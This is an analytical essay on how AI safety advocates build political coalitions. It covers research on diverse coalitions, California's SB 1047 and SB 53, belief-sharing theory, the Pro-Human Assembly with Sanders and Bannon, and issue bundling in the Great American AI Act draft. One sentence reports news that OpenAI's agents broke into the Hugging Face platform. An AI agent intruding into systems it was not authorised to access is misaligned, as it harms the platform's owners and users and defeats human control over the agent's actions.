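Dwidar's later work covers 1,700 coalitions campaigning for social, racial and economic justice. In *Power to the Partners*, published in Stanford Social Innovation Review, she explains that only coalitions that combined varied backgrounds and specialties with structures that helped members learn from each other and adapt succeeded systematically. A list of unlike organisations that never work together would have the variety but lack those structures.

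### When working together doesn't pay

Dodyk cites two early studies, from 2004 and 2006, that found either no correlation or a negative one between lobbying in a coalition and success. They tested coalitions in general, so they don't contradict the later findings on diversity, but they do suggest that forming a coalition doesn't automatically help.

The clearest evidence that diversity can be associated with less success comes from Junk's *When Diversity Works* (2019). The study analysed 122 coalitions on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and measured how far each coalition attained its policy preferences. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on issues where many advocates were active, but less success on issues where few were.

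Junk argues that policymakers worry more about a political backlash when many groups are watching. Competition among those groups also gives unlike partners more reason to cooperate efficiently. On an issue few groups follow, a diverse coalition still has to negotiate a common position, but policymakers are less interested in it.

A federal law on frontier developers attracts many lobbyists, so Junk's result suggests that a diverse alliance would help there. But an amendment on who may certify an AI auditor might attract only a handful. Three safety groups with the same view could probably handle that better by themselves than in an alliance with unions and churches. The pattern may not hold exactly in the United States, because the five countries Junk studied all have parliamentary governments, where parties control more of the legislative process than in Washington.

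Hojnacki (1997), in *Interest Groups' Decisions to Join Alliances or Work Alone*, found that groups were more likely to join alliances when they faced strong organised opposition or when an organisation they considered essential to success was already a member. Groups with a narrow interest in an issue more often worked alone, because a joint position might sacrifice the one provision they cared about. AI safety groups have both a narrow interest, which favours working alone, and a rich, well-organised opponent, which favours joining.

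Members also differ greatly in how much they do. In *Lobbying Together* (1999), Hula studied Washington coalitions in which lobbyists with apparently little in common work together. He distinguished a core that runs the campaign from specialists who work on particular provisions and peripheral members who mostly lend their names. Peripheral members can still gain from joining, for example by getting news from Capitol Hill or showing their own donors that they are active. Olson's theory predicts this kind of free-riding.

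Whether an organisation that lends only its name is useful to campaigners depends on how diversity produces influence. The name adds almost nothing to pooled resources or expertise. It could still reassure a senator, though that may not last if her staff call the organisation and find that nobody there has read the bill. More hopefully, Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that having members from both parties may encourage groups to contribute more if they take it as a sign that the coalition will win.

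### Whether varied support causes success

These studies mostly compare proposals that attracted varied support with proposals that didn't. But groups have good reason to back proposals that look likely to succeed.

Varied coalitions could appear to help bills pass even if they only tend to back bills that were already likely to pass. Suppose 50 promising bills each have a 60% chance of passing, and another 50 each have a 20% chance. Varied coalitions back 40 of the promising bills and 10 of the others, but their support has no effect. On average, 26 of the 50 bills they back would pass, compared with 14 of the 50 they don't. A researcher who couldn't tell which bills were promising would find a gap of 24 percentage points and might credit the coalitions with it.

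Lorenz tried to deal with this problem by controlling for the sponsor's position, the number of co-sponsors and the total number of groups lobbying on the bill. He accepted that a bill may attract more organisations as it advances, but saw no reason why the newcomers would consistently come from new industries or favour the bill. That is a plausible assumption, but groups can also anticipate a bill's success before a committee acts, by talking to its staff.

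The content of a bill may also explain both its support and its success. In a study of 1,007 bills, Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz found that moderate proposals advanced more often than partisan ones. A moderate AI bill might please both a trade association and a consumer group, but it might also pass without the support of either. If so, campaigners would need to moderate the bill itself, and recruiting dissimilar partners for the original text would achieve little.

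Selection can also make diversity look less useful than it is. Sponsors who expect a hard fight have more reason to seek unlikely allies, so some diverse coalitions will form around bills that were already unlikely to pass. The evidence therefore fits a modest benefit on contested issues, but it doesn't show how much a particular partner raises a bill's chance of passage.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

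State senator Scott Wiener wrote two California bills on catastrophic risk from AI. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main test for coverage | A model trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | A model trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
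| Safety plan | Write, publish in redacted form and follow | Publish and follow |
| Release of a model | Forbidden if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a published report |
| Full shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Reporting of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
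| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Sponsoring organisations | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice | Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action, Encode |
| Other supporters | The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the service workers' union SEIU, the National Organization for Women, Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Anthropic |
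| Opponents | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce, several Democratic members of Congress | The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress |

(The lists of supporters and opponents give only the most prominent names.)

SB 1047 failed despite support from unions, a women's organisation, youth campaigners and some of the world's best-known AI researchers. These backers may have helped it through the legislature, but they didn't persuade the governor. Two of its three sponsoring organisations then sponsored SB 53. The alliance may have been necessary both times, but its core changed too little to explain why SB 53 succeeded.

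SB 53's lighter demands fit the outcome better as an explanation. The bill dropped SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, its shutdown requirement and its audits. Much of what remained was familiar to the companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all voluntarily published safety frameworks before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so a duty to publish one would add little to what they already did.

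Newsom's stated reason for vetoing SB 1047 doesn't fully explain why he rejected that bill but signed SB 53. He objected that SB 1047 singled out models by their size and cost without considering whether people would use them in risky settings. But SB 53 also relies on a computing threshold, and its additional test is based on revenue, not use. If this objection had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too.

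After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to advise on rules for frontier models. Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, had publicly opposed the bill. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the group published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and outside assessment. At the start of that year, SB 53 covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the duties to publish safety plans and report incidents in July, after the report came out.

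The timing suggests that the report shaped the bill, and the report gave Newsom a reason to sign that he could attribute to his own advisers. The July version also required audits from 2030, in line with the report's support for outside assessment. But legislators removed that requirement before the final vote, so expert backing evidently wasn't enough to keep it in the bill.

In August 2024 Anthropic wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, but it did not endorse the bill. It endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, did not endorse SB 53 but asked Newsom to treat companies that met certain federal or European commitments as complying with California's rules.

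The signalling argument implies that Anthropic's support should have been more informative to Newsom than another safety group's, because the law would bind Anthropic itself. But Anthropic already did much of what the law would require and could gain from imposing the same duties on its rivals, which weakens the signal. Anthropic also endorsed the bill after Wiener had eased its requirements, which probably explains part of the company's change in position.

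Lighter demands therefore seem the best single explanation, with the report second. Two bills are too few to separate these causes confidently, and other things changed between the veto and the signing. In July 2025, for example, the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, which may have made Newsom more willing to show what a state could do.

Whether the lighter bill, SB 53, was a good trade depends on how likely each bill was to pass and how much of SB 1047's risk reduction SB 53 kept. Suppose SB 53 was certain to become law and a second attempt at SB 1047 had a 30% chance. If the campaigns cost the same, SB 53 was the better choice only if it kept more than 30% of the risk reduction. Someone who thinks published plans and incident reports change how companies behave could easily believe SB 53 met that threshold. Someone who thinks most of SB 1047's risk reduction came from the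 audits and the release ban would have reason to doubt it.

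## Which beliefs partners must share

Anthropic and the sponsors of SB 53 had to agree on one bill in one state. A federal campaign may last for years, and its members can't foresee every amendment they will have to decide on together. The best-known theory of what keeps political allies together for that long is the advocacy coalition framework, which the political scientists Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created in the 1980s. They thought allies could disagree about a great deal as long as they shared certain beliefs about the subject they were working on.

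### Three levels of belief

No one can follow everything that happens in a policy field, so people use their existing beliefs to decide which information matters. *The advocacy coalition framework* (Weible and Nohrstedt, 2012) describes these beliefs as a three-level hierarchy.

A senator might believe that government should protect ordinary people from powerful companies. This is a deep core belief if she applies it to medicine and banking as well as AI. She might also think that AI companies may lose control of the systems they are building and that a public authority should be able to stop them. These are policy core beliefs, because they apply to all of AI policy but to little else. If she wants companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, that is a secondary belief, because it concerns one detail of one measure.

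Sabatier compared a change in deep core beliefs to a religious conversion. Policy core beliefs can change, but slowly. People give up secondary beliefs most readily, and Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected them to do so before admitting any weakness in their policy core. The senator might well settle for 15 days, the usual deadline in SB 53, but she would be much slower to accept that companies can police themselves.

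In this theory, the members of an advocacy coalition share policy core beliefs and coordinate their actions to a nontrivial degree. Many alliances commonly called coalitions would not qualify, because their members share only an aim. Deep core beliefs are too general to hold a campaign together, since two people who both value liberty may reach opposite views on regulating AI. Agreement on a reporting deadline is too narrow, because it gives allies no reason to stay together once Congress has set one.

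Shared policy core beliefs make cooperation easier because allies can predict each other's answers to new questions. If 20 amendments come up during a campaign, partners who independently agree on 90% of them have two disputes to settle, while partners who agree on 60% have eight.

Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith predicted that the sides in a major controversy would stay much the same for about a decade. They also expected leaders of groups formed around a cause to have less freedom to change position than leaders of groups formed around a material interest. If so, a union or a company could trade clauses more easily than a safety group whose supporters joined out of conviction. Weible and Nohrstedt report that tests of their framework's predictions about coalitions have had mixed results, with some members staying for years and others defecting.

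### Coalitions of convenience

Partners in a coalition of convenience cooperate for reasons other than shared policy core beliefs. They may have a common opponent, need each other's money or already know each other. Ingold, Fischer and Cairney (2017), in *Drivers for Policy Agreement in Nascent Subsystems*, studied fracking policy in Switzerland and Britain while it was still new and found that the people involved relied strongly on former contacts rather than on shared ideology or leadership.

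AI is a fairly new subject for most legislators and unions, so its coalitions may form as they do on other new issues. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) surveyed organisations working on three new issues in Switzerland: 22 on fracking, 47 on food waste and 37 on antibiotic resistance. Each organisation ranked broad priorities such as public health and economic efficiency, which the researchers treated as policy core beliefs. It also rated specific measures, which they treated as secondary beliefs, and named the organisations it strongly coordinated with. The researchers then sorted the organisations into two groups by their priorities and, separately, into two groups by the measures they supported.

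Sorting the organisations by priorities produced different groups from sorting them by the measures they favoured. On fracking, six left-wing and green organisations shared priorities that set them apart, while four others stood apart on measures because they opposed a ban. The four reported 58% of the possible coordination links among themselves, compared with 27% for the six. On antibiotics, five organisations that opposed market-based measures reported 35% of their possible links, compared with 14% for the seven in the smaller group with shared priorities. Food waste showed no such pattern.

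These percentages come from small numbers, as the 58% is seven links out of twelve and the 35% is seven out of twenty. But they suggest that on a new issue, organisations may work together because they want the same measure, even if they rank their priorities differently. If so, a safety group looking for partners on outside audits could start with organisations that want audits, without first asking whether they worry about extinction.

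*Bridging the Gap* (2021), an essay on AI policy, argues that people who disagree about why to act should deliberately seek agreement on what to do. It calls the results "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Its examples include norms for publishing AI research that others could misuse, and policies to protect public debate from AI systems. People worried about present harms and people worried about distant ones could both support these.

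It is much less clear whether such alliances last. Ingold and colleagues surveyed each Swiss issue only once, so their data show who was cooperating but not for how long. Neither they nor Ingold, Fischer and Cairney followed coalitions of belief and coalitions of convenience over several years to compare them. Shared beliefs plausibly make a coalition last longer, but this claim rests more on theory than on direct comparison. A coalition of convenience may not need to last if its members want only one law and can pass it soon.

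### The devil shift

A common opponent can bring allies together, but it can also distort their judgement. Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin (1987) used the term "devil shift" for people's tendency to see their opponents as stronger and more malicious than they are. They suggested that people overestimate their opponents' strength because they remember defeats more vividly than victories. They also suggested that people overestimate their opponents' malice because they find it hard to think well of themselves and their opponents at the same time, and so exaggerate how far apart their values are.

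The evidence that people exaggerate their opponents' malice is better than the evidence that they exaggerate their opponents' power. Sabatier and his co-authors surveyed 200 people involved in land-use and water policy at Lake Tahoe. They found that people wrongly questioned their opponents' motives, but the results on power were mixed. Fischer, Ingold and colleagues (2015), in *Dealing with bad guys*, reached a similar conclusion from 212 interviews about nine Swiss policy decisions. Swiss politics is unusually consensual, so finding the devil shift there suggests that it is common elsewhere. It was stronger on social and economic issues than on others, which is a bad sign for AI politics now that it includes jobs and electricity bills.

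Shared beliefs may make the problem worse. In *Beliefs, social identity, and the view of opponents*, Nilsson, Sandström and Nohrstedt (2020) studied Swedish disputes over how to manage wolves, bears and other large carnivores. They compared each side's view of its own power with its opponents' view of that side's power. The gap was larger when they grouped people by belief than when they grouped them by identity, such as the kind of interest group they belonged to.

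Meeting opponents regularly doesn't reliably reduce the devil shift. The Swedish participants sat together on official committees, but it did not decline among them between 2013 and 2017. At Lake Tahoe, by contrast, fewer people showed it in 2004 than in 1984, after the two sides had negotiated a new management plan.

The devil shift can help a coalition, because members who overestimate their opponents also overestimate the danger of doing nothing, so they may work harder and argue less among themselves. But they may also turn away useful partners. In September 2026, after leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, Steve Bannon, a former White House strategist and host of a pro-Trump podcast, accused AI companies of using the crisis to build "a moat, a cartel", as Scripps News reported.

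Bannon may be right. A researcher has to compare what someone believes about an opponent with the truth to show a devil shift, and a company's motives are hard to observe. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 may have been partly self-interested. But a coalition built on the belief that AI companies always lie would find it hard to accept such an endorsement, even when it could help a bill pass.

### Studies of AI policy

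Few researchers have applied the advocacy coalition framework to AI. In the 2025 conference paper *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, Müller-Perron and a co-author identified two American coalitions during the Biden administration by coding their beliefs, resources and strategies. "Innovation regulationists" wanted minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists" wanted stricter controls. The paper attributes the lack of binding rules largely to the innovation regulationists' influence.

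*The Dragon's Global AI Dream* (2025) uses Chinese news reports from 2013 onwards to trace how technology companies and civic groups formed coalitions and influenced China's role in global AI governance. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis, compares the beliefs that organisations expressed in a 2020 European Commission consultation with the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024.

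This evidence is too limited to settle how much AI campaigners must agree on. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith advised studying a policy field for at least ten years, and a single presidency covers less than half of that. Sorting people into supporters of more and less regulation also hides disagreements that matter for how broad a coalition is, since Bannon, Bernie Sanders and academics who study biased algorithms might all count as favouring stricter controls.

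### The Pro-Human Assembly

Bannon and Sanders spoke one after the other at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports an audience of nearly 300. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, organised the event. It had published the March 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training.

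The Assembly promoted the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute had released six months earlier. According to the institute's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the participating groups wrote the declaration at several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. These groups included unions, evangelical leaders, progressive campaigners and conservative broadcasters. More than 900 individuals and 313 organisations have now signed it.

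*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles under five headings, from human control of AI to the legal liability of companies. It would ban developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Highly autonomous systems would need independent review before anyone developed them. Other principles would require companies to label AI-generated content, test chatbots for their effect on suicidal users and avoid addictive designs. The text mentions neither China nor preemption.

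Some supporters have different priorities. The Tech Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, endorsed "the spirit" of the principles but added that work must be central to any AI policy. It also asked for stronger bargaining rights and copyright protection. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after using a chatbot, told Curi (*Scoop*, 2026) that parents would not accept a bad AI law in return for a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers praised an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on students' data, so at least one speaker was willing to make deals with the companies Bannon distrusts.

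Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI was dangerous and that a few rich executives had too much control over it, but they disagreed on what to do. Sanders announced that he and Greg Casar would soon introduce the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make a ban permanent. He also urged Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with Chinese President Xi Jinping.

Bannon told the same audience that the answer was executive action, "not legislation". The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* reports that he wanted to deny China advanced chips, bar Chinese nationals from American AI laboratories and shut Chinese entities out of American capital markets. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reports that he wanted these measures in place before the country turned to domestic rules.

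The table compares their positions with those of four others. It includes House speaker Mike Johnson because he opposed the restrictions most of the Assembly's speakers wanted. A belief counts as deep core if its holder applies it well beyond AI, as policy core if it concerns the basic direction of AI policy or who should have authority over it, and as secondary if it concerns a particular measure. The labels are a matter of judgement, since nobody has surveyed these six about how firmly they hold each belief. A dash means that the statements used for the table don't cover the subject.

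| | Superintelligence ban | Outside audits or review | Preemption | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders | Permanent ban by statute (policy core) | Federal approval before deployment (secondary) | States should be free to restrict AI (policy core) | Treaty to pause advanced AI (policy core) |
| Steve Bannon | Signed the declaration's conditional ban, but wants the president to act, not Congress (policy core) | Signed the declaration's call for independent oversight (policy core) | Opposed the 2025 moratorium on state laws (policy core) | No cooperation with the Chinese Communist Party (deep core); no chips for China (secondary) |
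| Future of Life Institute | Ban until scientists and the public support development (policy core) | Independent oversight with power to prohibit (policy core) | Campaigns for federal and state rules (policy core) | — |
| AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Supports the spirit of the declaration (policy core) | Transparency and accountability in how people use AI (secondary) | Wants federal, state and local action (policy core) | — |
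| Anthropic | Its leaders want slower development (policy core) | Thought SB 1047, with yearly audits, was probably worth its costs (secondary) | Funds opponents of a network that wants federal law to replace state rules (policy core) | Favours limits on chip exports (secondary) |
| Mike Johnson | No moratorium (policy core) | Companies should police safety themselves (policy core) | — | The United States must stay ahead (policy core); supports limits on chip exports (secondary) |

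(Sanders's position on state laws comes from Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, who attributes it to progressives like him.)

Bannon is closer to Sanders than to Johnson on a ban and independent oversight, but closer to Johnson on China. A coalition organised around the danger of superintelligence could include both Sanders and Bannon, but one organised around competition with China would probably split them.

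### Whether agreeing on the danger is enough

Researchers draw the line between policy core and secondary beliefs in different places. For Nilsson and colleagues, policy core beliefs include views on how serious a problem is, what causes it and how to solve it, which covers who should act and with what instruments. On that definition, Sanders and Bannon share some policy core beliefs but not others. Ingold and colleagues treat policy instruments as secondary, so much of the dispute over a statute or an executive order could be secondary, and the two men would look more like members of one coalition.

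A more useful test is what each man would accept if he could not have his preferred remedy. If Bannon would take a statutory ban over no ban, his preference for executive action is probably secondary. He had already signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which also called for a conditional prohibition, so he might accept one from Congress. But he rejected negotiation with China outright, so he might well prefer no agreement with China to the one Sanders wants.

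The two approaches to China are partly compatible. Sanders cited the nuclear agreements between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, and Bannon cited the containment of the Soviet Union. The United States did both in 1987, when it signed a missile treaty with the Soviet Union while still restricting exports of advanced technology to it. A negotiator could in principle combine chip controls with a treaty on superintelligence. But Bannon's hostility to the Chinese Communist Party seems to be a deep core belief, the kind least likely to change.

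Agreement on the danger is therefore a policy core belief, but it isn't enough for a joint campaign on every remedy. Sanders and Bannon might both back a domestic ban that left out China, but Bannon probably wouldn't back a bill that required treaty talks. Even on a domestic ban, they have cooperated little so far. Speaking at the same event takes much less coordination than drafting a bill together or dividing up the senators to lobby.

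Supporters of the Assembly can reply that it didn't need to produce a bill. The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished how a problem gets politicians' attention from how experts and officials develop solutions. People who share only their alarm about a problem can still help it get attention. A warning from Sanders and Bannon together may also be harder to dismiss as partisan than one from either alone.

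Later events offer some support for this view. Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the following day. Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill a week after that. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) notes that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

But it is hard to credit the Assembly with either event. Sanders already had the bill planned when he spoke, and Warren's announcement also followed the AI leaders' call for a slowdown and the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The show of unity also had no visible effect on the White House. Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" the day before the Assembly.

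Even if shared alarm gets Congress to act, it doesn't determine what Congress does. WKAR described a House vote planned for the week of the Assembly as a nod to voters' anxiety about AI, but the bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act, was about electricity prices near data centres. For a group worried about catastrophe, such a bill would be a poor result from a campaign about losing control of AI.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a broad alarm raises the chance of Congress passing some major AI law from 20% to 40%. If the law would achieve 30% of the risk reduction a safety group wants, with or without the alarm, the expected gain doubles from 6% to 12% of that reduction. But if the alarm attracts so many other concerns that the law achieves only 10%, the expected gain falls to 4%, below the original 6%. A safety group that helps raise a broad alarm therefore needs a specific proposal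 ready and enough partners who have already agreed to support it.

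## Combining catastrophic-risk rules with other AI issues in one law

Partners who promise to support a safety group's proposal usually want something in return, and the most obvious offer is a chapter of the bill on their own issue. Issue bundling means putting provisions on several subjects into one bill or campaign so that supporters of each support the whole. An omnibus bill bundles many subjects, which may have little to do with each other.

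Legislators can also trade votes by promising to support each other's separate bills. Political scientists call any such exchange of votes logrolling. These promises are risky because a legislator whose bill has passed can then vote against her partner's. If both measures are in one bill, neither can pass without the other.

### How vote trading helps and how it backfires

Suppose a legislature has three members. Anna wants outside audits of AI developers, Ben wants retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and Carla wants neither. The table shows what each measure would be worth to each of them.

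| | Anna | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | +6 | −2 | −2 |
| Retraining | −2 | +6 | −2 |
| Both | +4 | +4 | −4 |

On separate votes, both measures lose by two to one. If Anna and Ben trade votes or combine the measures, both pass by two to one. Anna and Ben gain 4 each and Carla loses 4, so the three together are better off by 4.

Ben accepts the audits because he dislikes them only a little. If they made him 7 worse off instead of 2, the package would leave him 1 worse off than no law, and he would vote against it. Bundling therefore works best when each partner cares a lot about one chapter and not much about the others. If a partner strongly opposes one chapter, the whole bill can fail, including the parts that partner wanted.

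William Riker and Steven Brams showed in *The Paradox of Vote Trading* (1973) that a series of trades can leave every legislator worse off, even though each trade benefits the two who make it. In a simplified version of their argument, three legislators each sponsor two bills. Every bill that passes is worth 3 to its sponsor and −2 to each of the others. Without trades, every bill fails by two to one and everyone ends with 0.

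Now Anna and Ben trade votes on one bill each. Each gains 3 from their own bill and loses 2 from the other's, a net gain of 1, while Carla loses 4. Ben and Carla then make the same kind of trade on two other bills, and Carla and Anna on the last two. Everyone has gained 1 twice and lost 4 once, and so ends with −2. Anna couldn't have protected herself by refusing to trade, because Ben and Carla would still have traded and left her with −4.

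These bills do more harm than good, since each gives its sponsor a gain of 3 and the other two legislators a loss of 4. Weingast's local projects were worth 10 and cost 6, so passing all of them helped everyone. If every bill in the series did more good than harm, the trades could not leave all three legislators worse off. The paradox is therefore a reason for a group to examine closely the chapters it accepts in exchange for its own. A safety group that accepts a subsidy and a ban on state laws in return for an audit rule has to count the harm they do, including harm to people who had no part in the bargain.

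### When a package helps a bill through Congress

Glen Krutz's *Hitching a Ride* (2001) studies omnibus bills in Congress in the decades after the Second World War. A typical omnibus bill has other measures attached to a core that most members support or feel they have to pass. Members who dislike an attachment may accept it to get the core, and the president has to sign or veto the whole bill. Krutz argues that leaders use omnibus bills to get around gridlock, which could make these bills attractive from January 2027, when Democrats will control Congress and a Republican will be president.

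On this account, a weak provision is more likely to pass when it is attached to legislation that has to pass, and being part of a package in which nothing has to pass helps it much less. Even must-pass legislation won't protect a provision that members can remove separately. In 2025, the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill and passed the rest.

Committees are another obstacle. The House sends a bill to every committee with authority over part of it, so each added subject can add a committee that may delay the bill or demand changes. If a bill needed eight committees and each independently had a 90% chance of finishing in time, the chance that all eight would finish in time would be only 43%. House leaders can set deadlines for committees or bypass them, but they will do so only for a bill they want.

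More than 40 state constitutions limit a bill to one subject, but Congress has no general rule of this kind. Courts usually interpret the state rules leniently. California has one, and SB 53 still combined safety duties with a public computing cluster. Washington State's Supreme Court was stricter in 2000, when it struck down a tax-limiting ballot initiative partly because it covered more than one subject. A coalition that can combine audits, chatbots and electricity costs in one bill in Congress may therefore need several bills in a state legislature.

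### What voters think of packages

Some of the best evidence on how bundling affects public opinion comes from climate policy. Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) ran a conjoint experiment in which about 2,500 Americans chose between policy packages. The features of the packages varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one changed support. Adding social and economic measures such as affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee made climate packages more popular. The researchers suggested that such packages could widen the climate coalition, particularly among people of colour.

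Voters in Washington State rejected two carbon prices, one in a narrow initiative and one in a broad one, after months of advertising against them. Respondents in an experiment choose a package without facing that kind of advertising.

The narrow initiative, I-732, got 40.7% of the vote in 2016. It would have taxed carbon and returned the money mainly by cutting the state sales tax and a business tax and by supplementing the incomes of poorer working families. Several environmental and labour groups declined to support it, partly because it would have spent nothing on clean energy or the communities most affected by pollution.

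A coalition of environmental groups, unions, tribes and organisations of people of colour then wrote I-1631, which would have charged a similar starting price and spent the revenue on clean energy, forests, water and affected communities. This broad initiative lost in 2018 with 43.4% of the vote, 2.7 percentage points more than the earlier initiative.

That difference is a poor measure of what breadth added. Democrats did well in the 2018 election, which probably helped I-1631, but oil companies paid for most of a campaign of more than $30 million against it. Anderson, Marinescu and Shor compared the two votes in *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (2019) and estimated that the campaigns reduced support for a carbon tax by about 20 percentage points. Ideology explained 90% of the variation in results between precincts, and resistance to higher energy prices explained the opposition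 in the average precinct.

They also found that conservatives preferred the 2016 initiative and liberals preferred the 2018 one. The broader package therefore seems to have changed who supported a carbon price more than how many did. In a state with many liberals, that change might eventually help a carbon price pass. In the US Senate, where a safety bill needs at least four Republicans, adding chapters that win liberal support but lose conservative support could make the bill harder to pass, even if they raised its support in national polls.

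### The Great American AI Act

The best-documented attempt to put catastrophic risk into a federal omnibus bill began on 4 June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats joined them. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), published by Obernolte's office, records the six members' reasons. Trahan stressed workers and accountability for the most powerful systems. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, wanted to avoid "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" while leaving states able to protect children. Bundling is meant to let members support the same text for different reasons, as they did here.

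The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Lori Trahan's office, describes four titles, the first of which covers catastrophic risk. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to write, publish and follow a plan for managing that risk. The draft also required them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Developers would have hired auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office. The draft would have established the Center in law and given it $100 million a year. Violations could have cost $1 million a day. Employees who reported violations of federal AI law would have been protected against retaliation, with remedies including reinstatement and double back pay.

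The draft set the threshold for catastrophic risk far below human extinction. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it covered foreseeable risks of killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or of destroying property worth over $1 billion. The model would have to cause this harm in certain ways, such as by helping to develop a weapon of mass destruction or acting harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

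Many of these duties were already in state law. In its *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), Lori Trahan's office presented them as raising leading state laws to national standards. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), traced them to laws in California and New York and to an Illinois bill that the governor was about to sign. Only the Illinois bill required outside audits. For a company that already complied with all three, the draft would have added little beyond federal enforcement and more frequent audits.

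In return, states would have lost the power for three years to make or enforce laws specifically about the development of AI models, which covered whatever a developer did before deploying a model. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws, such as those against fraud. But the preemption clause reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Trahan's office named two other California laws the clause would affect, one that makes developers publish summaries of their training data and one on watermarking AI-generated content. Artists and campaigners against deepfakes would therefore have lost some legal protection in exchange for the safety chapter.

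DLA Piper notes that the duties to publish safety plans and undergo audits would also have expired after three years. If Congress had then done nothing, states would have regained their powers and developers would have lost their main federal obligations. A safety group would have been accepting temporary limits on states in return for temporary federal duties on developers, and would have faced another fight over both in 2029 or soon after.

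Most of the other titles offered something to people with other concerns. Employers who made mass layoffs would have had to disclose whether AI was a substantial factor. The Labor Department would have forecast employment in at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI and studied an assistance programme for displaced workers. Up to eight community and technical colleges in different regions would have become "Centers of AI Excellence", a benefit Congress can distribute by district. Conservatives who think the government pushes technology companies to censor speech would have got a study of the question. Other provisions included higher penalties for AI-enabled fraud, grants to secure open-source software, and public computing resources for researchers.

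The closest thing to a must-pass core in the draft was an extension to 2035 of a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. That law's protections were due to expire in September 2026. But Congress could extend the law without adopting anything else in the draft, so including the extension did little to protect the safety chapter.

According to DLA Piper's list, twelve existing bills supplied much of the draft's text. Two of them, on fraud and research prizes, were by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, but including them did not win his support for the draft. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix 2026) reports that the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, which Lieu co-chaired, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The AFL-CIO also criticised the preemption clause, despite the chapter on workers.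 Lieu's choice is weak evidence because he is only one person, and the subjects of his two bills may not have been his main concerns. But the pattern fits the example of Ben, for whom a single chapter could outweigh the one he wanted.

According to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, the White House was sceptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies. The draft had lost Democratic support over its preemption clause, and the clause hadn't secured the president's support.

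### The split and the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into separate bills by committee. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. In September, Saxena reported that 11 of the bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July, although the same article gives 11 as the total number of bills. None had reached the House floor.

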